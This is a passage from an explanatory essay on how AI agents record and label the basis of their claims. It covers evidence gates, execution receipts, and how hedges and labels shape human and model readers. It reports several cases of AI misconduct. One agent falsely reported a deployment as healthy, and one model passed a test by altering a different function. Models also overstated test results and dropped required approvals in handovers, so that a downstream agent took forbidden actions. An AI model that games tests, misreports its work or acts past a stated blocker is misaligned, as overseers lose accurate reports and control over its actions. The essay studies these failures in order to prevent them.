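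He and Yu propose that the software give each stored claim a type and record what it depends on, how long it is valid and who may see it. The types fall into three groups:

- observed events, and reports with a known author
- material derived from other claims, such as summaries and recorded beliefs
- unverified material, such as unchecked web text, hypotheses and what the model absorbed in training

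A claim that depends on unverified material can never become an observed event or an attributed report, however often the agent retrieves it. Before the agent makes a statement about itself or its user, a gate checks that accepted and current evidence supports it. The gate also traces claims to their origins, so three notes that summarise the same web page count as one source.

He and Yu compared three rules on 24 cases they wrote, 19 of which contained a statement that the agent should not make without qualification. A rule that accepted everything in memory released all 19 statements, and a rule that checked only a tag naming the source released 18. The typed rule released none of them, but did release all five statements that had proper support. In two of the 19 cases it reported to the user that the stored claims conflicted, and in the other 17 it blocked the statement.

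The perfect score mainly shows that the program follows its own rules, because the cases supplied claims in a structured form and no live model took part. A real agent writes ordinary sentences, so software would first have to extract the claims correctly. The failure of simple source tags is more informative, though it also depends on the choice of cases. A tag such as "told by the user" doesn't show that a permission has expired, that the user has since changed their mind, or that two notes trace back to the same message. When the billing agent stores "the manual gives the timestamps as UTC", it should therefore store the page's version and date along with the label "told".

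### What a record can settle

An execution record can show whether a command ran, what it returned, and which version of the work the result belongs to. In one case from Yang and colleagues, an agent uploaded a fix and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy". The health check did run, but its output showed an older version of the code. A checker that looked only for a healthy result would have passed the report.

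Even these facts depend on where the software makes the record. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 47,828 commands from real sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Among commands that contained code, special characters or long text, the tool changed 12% before they ran. When the change affected backslashes, the wrong action ran without a reported error in 80.7% of cases. Suppose the billing agent searches for `\bto_invoice_date\b`, where `\b` marks the edge of a word. If the backslashes disappear, the program searches for `bto_invoice_dateb` and finds nothing. A receipt for the command as the agent wrote it would then support a false claim that `to_invoice_date` is absent, so the software should record the command that ran.

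The record may also have gaps. Maxwell's system captures every tool call only if the agent has no other way to act, such as direct access to a command line, which coding agents often have. *Record Sufficiency* distinguishes a log's integrity from its completeness. A valid signature shows that nobody has altered a receipt, but not that every action has a receipt.

### Whether the tests cover the fault

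A test can pass without checking the right thing, as with the billing tests that use only noon payments. *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) gives an example from Django, a toolkit for building websites. Programs often hold back text they have written and send it later. A command called `flush` is supposed to send it at once, but it had no effect, and the task was to repair it. One model left `flush` as it was and changed the `write` command to send the text every time it ran.

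The official test wrote some text, called `flush`, wrote more text and then checked whether anything had been sent on. It passed because the two `write` commands had done the sending. When Gao cleared the evidence left by the first `write` and called `flush` alone, `flush` still did nothing. The change had also broken `write` for outputs that don't support flushing. A receipt would correctly record a pass, but only someone who read the test could see that it didn't check `flush` separately from `write`.

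Models can also reach the right verdict from a test while describing it inaccurately. In another of Gao's experiments, models read test results and reported what the results established. All 122 usable verdicts were correct, but 16 of the answers misreported the facts and 11 others claimed more than the evidence allowed. A checker that compared only the final "pass" or "fail" with the record would have missed all 27.

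### Whether an inference is sound

An execution record shows what an agent read, but Wang and colleagues point out that a tool's output can influence a conclusion without supporting it. Links between published claims and their sources have a similar limit. In *Data Journalist Agent*, Lin, El and colleagues (2026) link the claims in computer-written news articles to lines of code or web pages, and state that this establishes traceability "rather than factual correctness". Readers don't have to search for the evidence, but they still have to judge it.

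Sometimes the record is not enough to explain even an error that nobody disputes. Yang and colleagues couldn't classify 56 of the 395 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected, because the records didn't establish the facts well enough. A checker should be able to leave such claims undecided instead of passing or failing them.

A developer can often check an inference better by running a new test than by rereading the old record. If the time-zone diagnosis is right, a payment at 8 p.m. in New York should produce a wrong date in the old code and a correct one in the repaired code. If the agent ran both versions, much of claim 2 would become an observation, with a receipt for each result.

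### Whether an empty search was wide enough

Sanayei and colleagues require that a claim of absence match the scope of the search behind it. Sauron can go through every recorded call and so establish that an agent never called a certain tool. A search with no matches, or a truncated view of a file, doesn't establish that something is absent from the material it left out. Under this rule, the billing agent's two searches support "no other use in the `accounts` repository", but not "no other service calls the function".

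The record lists the folders the agent searched, so a program could check whether the search was complete if someone had also listed the folders the agent should have searched. In *Correct Is Not Governed*, Salas (2026) builds this idea into a system called MATRIX. Each task has a definition of done, which lists the evidence required before the task can close. The agent's own statement that it has finished is "an input claim, not sufficient evidence". In one test, an agent made six claims of completed work, one without the required evidence. A version that relied on the agent's review of its own plan closed the task anyway, but MATRIX kept it open.

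For the billing repair, the definition could require a search of all five repositories and a test payment after 7 p.m. Claim 4 would then fail automatically, and the developer would see which three repositories had not been searched. But somebody has to write the definition, and a poor one can do harm. Salas took a rule for judging whether case files were complete and tested it on synthetic files from outside the setting it was written for. In the first set, the rule blocked every incomplete file, but it also blocked every complete one. Similarly, a rule that requires a search of every repository could block a sound repair because the agent had no access to a repository that contains only images.

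## What readers and other AI models do with labels

A definition of done can make the billing agent disclose that it searched only two of the five repositories. The disclosure is useful only if the developer, or another agent that reads the report, acts differently because of it. Ideally, readers would check the poorly supported claims and keep accepting the sound ones. But people who see an AI system express doubt may become warier of everything it writes, and models that pass on a report often remove its expressions of doubt.

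### How people respond to stated uncertainty

Expressions of uncertainty can make readers more cautious without making them more accurate. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) summarizes early experiments with chatbots in which people were more likely to check an answer themselves if it contained a phrase such as "I'm not sure", and less likely to rely on wrong suggestions if the doubt was expressed in the first person. In the experiments by Friedman and colleagues, percentages tended to make readers more cautious than words did. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes research in which hedging lowered people's confidence and made them accept fewer answers, but didn't make them right more often.

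Hedging every claim can lead readers to make fewer correct decisions. Suppose a developer reads 100 claims, 80 of them true, and accepts 90% of both the true and the false ones. The developer accepts 72 true claims and rejects 2 false ones, which makes 74 correct decisions. If a hedge on every claim lowers both acceptance rates to 70%, the developer accepts 56 true claims and rejects 6 false ones, which makes 62 correct decisions. The hedges lead the developer to accept 4 fewer false claims but reject 16 more true ones, so they are worth having only if accepting a false claim does more than four times as much harm as rejecting a true one.

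People may also be unable to act on a warning. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* summarises another experiment, in which decisions didn't improve because the cases where the AI had low confidence were also hard for people. A developer who learns that the billing agent is unsure about month-end speed has the same problem, because only a timed run would resolve the uncertainty.

Explaining an AI's uncertainty doesn't seem to help people much. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), about 208 people made decisions with an AI's advice. One group saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, another saw an explanation of its verdict, and a third saw no explanation. Their average confidence in their decisions was 5.78, 5.70 and 5.78 respectively on a seven-point scale, and the groups reported relying on the AI about equally. People were slightly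 more confident when the AI's certainty was high (about 5.9) than when it was low (5.5 to 5.7).

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) measured accuracy as well. Participants answered 37.0% of the questions correctly on their own and 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer. They knew the AI had been right about 76% of the time, so they would probably have done better by accepting every answer. An explanation then raised their confidence but not their accuracy. The experiment's statistics imply that it had only about 27 participants.

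A record of accuracy may persuade readers more than any wording. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* also covers work by Rechkemmer and Yin, who found that an AI's stated confidence influenced whether people believed its answers, but its observed accuracy had a stronger effect on whether they accepted them.

### Checking in real conversations

Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, studied how people respond to chatbot answers outside the laboratory. They collected 489,283 answers from 2023 to 2025, each with the user's next message. In 368,644 cases, the user was replying to something checkable. A language model sorted these replies into accepting, checking (such as "What is your source?") and challenging (disputing the answer). Users checked or challenged 28.7% of the time.

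Hedges made little difference. If users check 10 unhedged answers for every 100 they accept, the study's estimate implies that they check about 11 per 100 when answers are hedged. Challenges rose by even less. In conversations that began with a request for technical help, hedges were associated with slightly more checking and about 14% less challenging, relative to acceptance. This is closer to what a designer would want, because a developer who asks what a claim is based on can learn more than one who disputes it.

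These figures can't show that hedges caused the checking. Chatbots may hedge more on hard questions, which people would check anyway. The conversations also omit anything users did elsewhere, so a developer who ran the code, found that it worked and moved on would count as accepting the answer.

Biswas and Lin also found that 31.9% of the answers appealed to research, experts or some other authority, while only 1.33% contained a web address. A small audit suggested that about a third of the apparent appeals were false matches, but without those, appeals would still outnumber addresses by about 16 to 1. A phrase such as "according to the provider's documentation" is therefore no substitute for the link that claim 3 needs. However, links may also raise trust too much, since in earlier experiments that Biswas and Lin cite, citations sometimes raised trust even when the support was weak.

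Companies may be reluctant to make doubt more visible. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) found that users were more satisfied with an AI they perceived as confident. Training on users' ratings could therefore also discourage honest labels.

### Why unlabelled claims can look verified

Warnings can also change how people read claims that don't carry one. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) showed 5,271 Americans 12 true and 12 false news headlines. For some participants, half of the false headlines carried the warning "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers". On a scale from 0 to 1, the warnings lowered the perceived accuracy of false headlines with a warning from 0.220 to 0.187. They also slightly raised the perceived accuracy of headlines without one, from 0.220 to 0.229 for false headlines and from 0.530 to 0.542 for true ones.

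This is a reasonable inference for readers to make. Let *p* be the chance that a claim is true before the reader sees any labels, and *c* the chance that someone checked it. If checkers make no mistakes and mark only the false claims, the chance that an unmarked claim is true is

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*))

With *p* at 80% and *c* at 50%, this comes to about 89%. The missing warning is evidence that the claim is true, because a checker might have caught it if it were false. If checkers also mark the claims they find true, an unmarked claim must be unchecked, and its probability stays at 80%.

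Pennycook and colleagues tested this remedy in a second experiment, in which 1,568 people said whether they would consider sharing headlines on social media. One group saw no labels, another saw "FALSE" on most of the false headlines, and a third also saw "TRUE" on most of the true ones.

| Headline | No labels | "FALSE" only | "FALSE" and "TRUE" |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, marked "FALSE" | – | 16.1% | 13.7% |
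| False, unmarked | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
| True, marked "TRUE" | – | – | 46.0% |
| True, unmarked | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |

When "FALSE" was the only label, 38.3% of participants thought that checkers had verified the unmarked headlines. Adding a "TRUE" label reduced this to 16.0%. Based on the figures for false headlines, using only the "FALSE" label would increase the sharing of false news if checkers marked less than about a third of it.

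Labels on AI-generated images have had similar side effects. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes a study in which labels made people more receptive to false claims illustrated with unlabelled human-made images, and more sceptical of true claims illustrated with labelled AI-generated images. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) suggests that implied truth and people misreading the label as a sign of misinformation may explain such a spillover. It notes that Altay and Gilardi found no spillover from AI labels on headlines, so the effect may depend on the type of material labelled.

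If the billing agent marked only claim 5 as "not measured", the developer might take the other four as verified, including claim 4, which rests on an incomplete search. The effect could be stronger than with headlines, because readers know that fact-checkers can't examine every story, but may expect an agent to have checked every claim in a five-claim report. Marking claim 2 as "inferred" could also make a correct diagnosis look doubtful, as in the Bulgarian football study.

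### When every claim carries a warning

If an agent attached a warning to every claim to avoid implied truth, the warnings would no longer help readers choose what to check. Suppose 10 of 100 claims are false. If the agent warns about 20 claims, including 8 of the false ones, 40% of the marked claims are false, compared with 2.5% of the rest. If it warns about all 100, 10% of the marked claims are false, the same share the developer would expect without labels.

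Readers may also stop noticing the warnings. Hospital staff often respond less to monitors that sound too many false alarms, and computer users click through familiar security messages. It is unclear whether developers would treat agent reports the same way, and the evidence from chatbots is only indirect. Biswas and Lin found hedges in 62% of the answers from the chatbot Grok. Across all the chatbots, hedges were only weakly linked to checking, which could mean that readers have learned to skip such phrases or that they never paid attention to them. Klein worries that a modest header may win an author extra trust, which would be another way for a routine warning to fail.

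The two side effects call for different kinds of label. To avoid implied truth, the agent can give a short, neutral basis for every claim, such as "ran it" or "read it". To avoid fatigue, it can warn only about the few claims that a decision depends on. In the billing report, the developer would see a basis for all five claims but warnings only on claims 4 and 5.

### How models respond to hearsay and belief markers

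When the reader is another model, fatigue is less of a concern, but the wording of a label still matters. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) gave models a short scene and asked how likely a statement about it was to be true. In separate queries, Jhang added one sentence that people had judged to make the statement more or less likely, and introduced it with either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that".

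The experiment covered 15 set-ups, each a model with a particular way of running it. When the sentence was presented as something "learned", estimates moved an average of 16.1 to 28.9 points in the expected direction. Presenting it as hearsay reduced the movement by 2.0 to 8.9 points in 13 set-ups and had no clear effect in the other two. The label therefore made a difference in most set-ups, but an anonymous rumour still had most of the influence of a fact. Jhang doesn't claim that the models should have discounted the rumour more, because the data contain only the right direction for each change, not the right size.

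The discount also depended on what the hearsay supported. The table gives the average change in probability, in points, for three of the newer models.

| New sentence | GPT-6.1-sol | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Gemini 3.8 Flash, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting, learned | +25.9 | +25.4 | +27.9 |
| Supporting, hearsay | +23.3 | +24.0 | +24.9 |
| Opposing, learned | −24.7 | −18.6 | −28.7 |
| Opposing, hearsay | −16.5 | −13.9 | −23.5 |

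All three discounted hearsay more when it counted against the statement. An agent in charge that was judging whether the billing repair is safe might therefore discount a second-hand report of a problem more than a second-hand reassurance. Jhang noticed the difference only after seeing the results and did not test it formally. A small older model, OLMo-2, showed the reverse.

Hearsay sometimes moved the models in the wrong direction as well. This happened to GPT-6.1-sol 11.7% of the time with hearsay, compared with 9.2% with learned sentences. For OLMo-2, the figures were 22.1% and 16.3%.

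In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026) worded false statements, such as that London is the capital of France, in 19 ways and tested whether models went along with them. They counted only facts that a model had got right beforehand. Across 16 models, citing an authority, as in "According to the World Factbook", was among the more persuasive forms, while "Might" and "My brother believes" were among the less persuasive. "I've heard that" was in neither group.

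The largest of these models had about 30 billion parameters, and in two of the three model families, larger models were harder to persuade, so the strongest current models may be more resistant. Still, the result for authorities raises a problem for labels such as "according to the provider's manual". An agent uses such a label to avoid vouching for a claim, but a second agent may believe the claim more because of it.

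### How summaries lose the limits of a claim

A second agent often passes the claim on in its own words and tends to drop the qualifications. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. It checked whether the summaries turned a result about particular participants into a general statement, moved a past-tense result into the present tense, or turned a finding into a recommendation. For example, "The drug helped 60% of the patients in this trial" might become "The drug helps patients".

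DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B overgeneralised in 26 to 73% of cases, while the Claude models did so least. Asking for accuracy often increased overgeneralisation. DeepSeek's rate rose from 26% with a simple request to summarise medical abstracts to 67% when the prompt told it to avoid inaccuracies. With the same change of prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate fell from 11% to 4%.

Those models are now old, but newer ones have a similar problem. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had models rewrite scientific findings and sentences from radiology reports, then used another model to judge whether the new version sounded more or less certain. In one case, a report gave a lung disease as one possible explanation for an empty space behind the breastbone, and the paraphrase presented it as the cause. Most models raised the certainty of a text 1.5 to 2 times as often as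 they lowered it. Larger versions weren't consistently better. Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 27.4% of the radiology sentences it paraphrased, usually making them sound more certain.

Repeated rewriting can inflate certainty further. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the radiology sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. With scientific findings, most of the change came in the first rewrite.

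Belem and colleagues also told the models to preserve the meaning, avoid unsupported content and keep the original certainty. With all three instructions, the share of distorted paraphrases of scientific findings fell only from 50.6% to 40.1%. The models now lowered the certainty of claims about as often as they raised it, so the average looked better although many individual claims were still distorted. Reducing the randomness of the output lowered overgeneralisation in Peters and Chin-Yee's tests but increased the distortion of certainty in Belem and colleagues' tests, so it isn't a dependable remedy either.

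Published science may already show the effect. *SciZoom* (2026) found that hedging words in the abstracts of machine-learning papers fell from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words, or by 22.8%, after language models came into wide use. The drop is consistent with models removing caution as they help with the writing, but it doesn't prove that they did.

### Claim 5 through two handovers

Suppose a subordinate agent repairs the billing fault and reports to a supervising agent. The supervisor writes a summary for a third agent, which writes the final report for the developer.

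| Document | Wording of claim 5 | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Subordinate's report | Month-end speed: not measured | – |
| Summary by the agent in charge | No slowdown expected at month-end | A gap in the evidence became a forecast |
| Final report to the developer | No slowdown at month-end | The forecast became a fact |

Nobody measured anything between the first version and the last. The second agent may have reasoned that a small repair rarely slows a program, and the third may have cut "expected" to save space. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) describes this pattern. One agent commits to an uncertain decision and passes on the result without the uncertainty, and the next agent treats that result as a settled premise.

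The closest experiment concerns conditions for acting rather than labels for evidence. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used office tasks with a blocker, such as a missing security approval that was required before anyone could send a document. A reviewing model correctly identified the blocker, a second model wrote a handover, and a third chose what to do. In one example, the second model mentioned the approval in the handover but called it a formality, and the third model asked to send the document.

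The blocker survived every time the handover carried it unchanged. After several rounds of compression, 97.2% of the handovers had weakened or lost it, and the last model chose a forbidden action in 31.9% of cases. Sun and colleagues then restored four pieces of information to 64 weakened handovers: that the work must stop, what is missing, who can supply it and what to do meanwhile. With these restored, the last model recognised the blocker in 99.2% of runs, up from 6.2%, and forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to none.

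The instruction to stop mattered most. In a related test, adding it alone reduced forbidden actions from 81.2% to none, while adding only a description of what was missing left them at 73.4%. These figures partly reflect the set-up, because under the last model's instructions a caveat was no obstacle to acting, and a more careful agent might stop at one. But the result suggests that "not measured" is too weak a label if the developer wants the release to wait for a measurement.

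A fixed format makes it harder to lose such details. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that agents hand over named fields instead of a paragraph, so that software can check whether anything is missing. The choice of fields matters, because *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* warns that a structured field can hide uncertainty too. A field reading "slowdown: no" would be as misleading as the sentence in the final report. For claim 5, a safer record would be:

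| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The month-end run will finish before 6 a.m. |
| Basis | Not measured |
| Evidence | None |
| Effect on release | Do not release yet |
| What would settle it | A timed run on a copy of last month's data |
| Who can do it | The billing team |
| Until then | Keep the repair out of the live service |

Each agent could write its own summary, but the software would copy this record unchanged and print the basis beside the claim wherever it appears. An agent could not change the basis to "expected". The software would change it to "observed" and fill in the evidence field only if it had a receipt for a timed run. It would lift the hold on the release only if that run had finished before 6 a.m.
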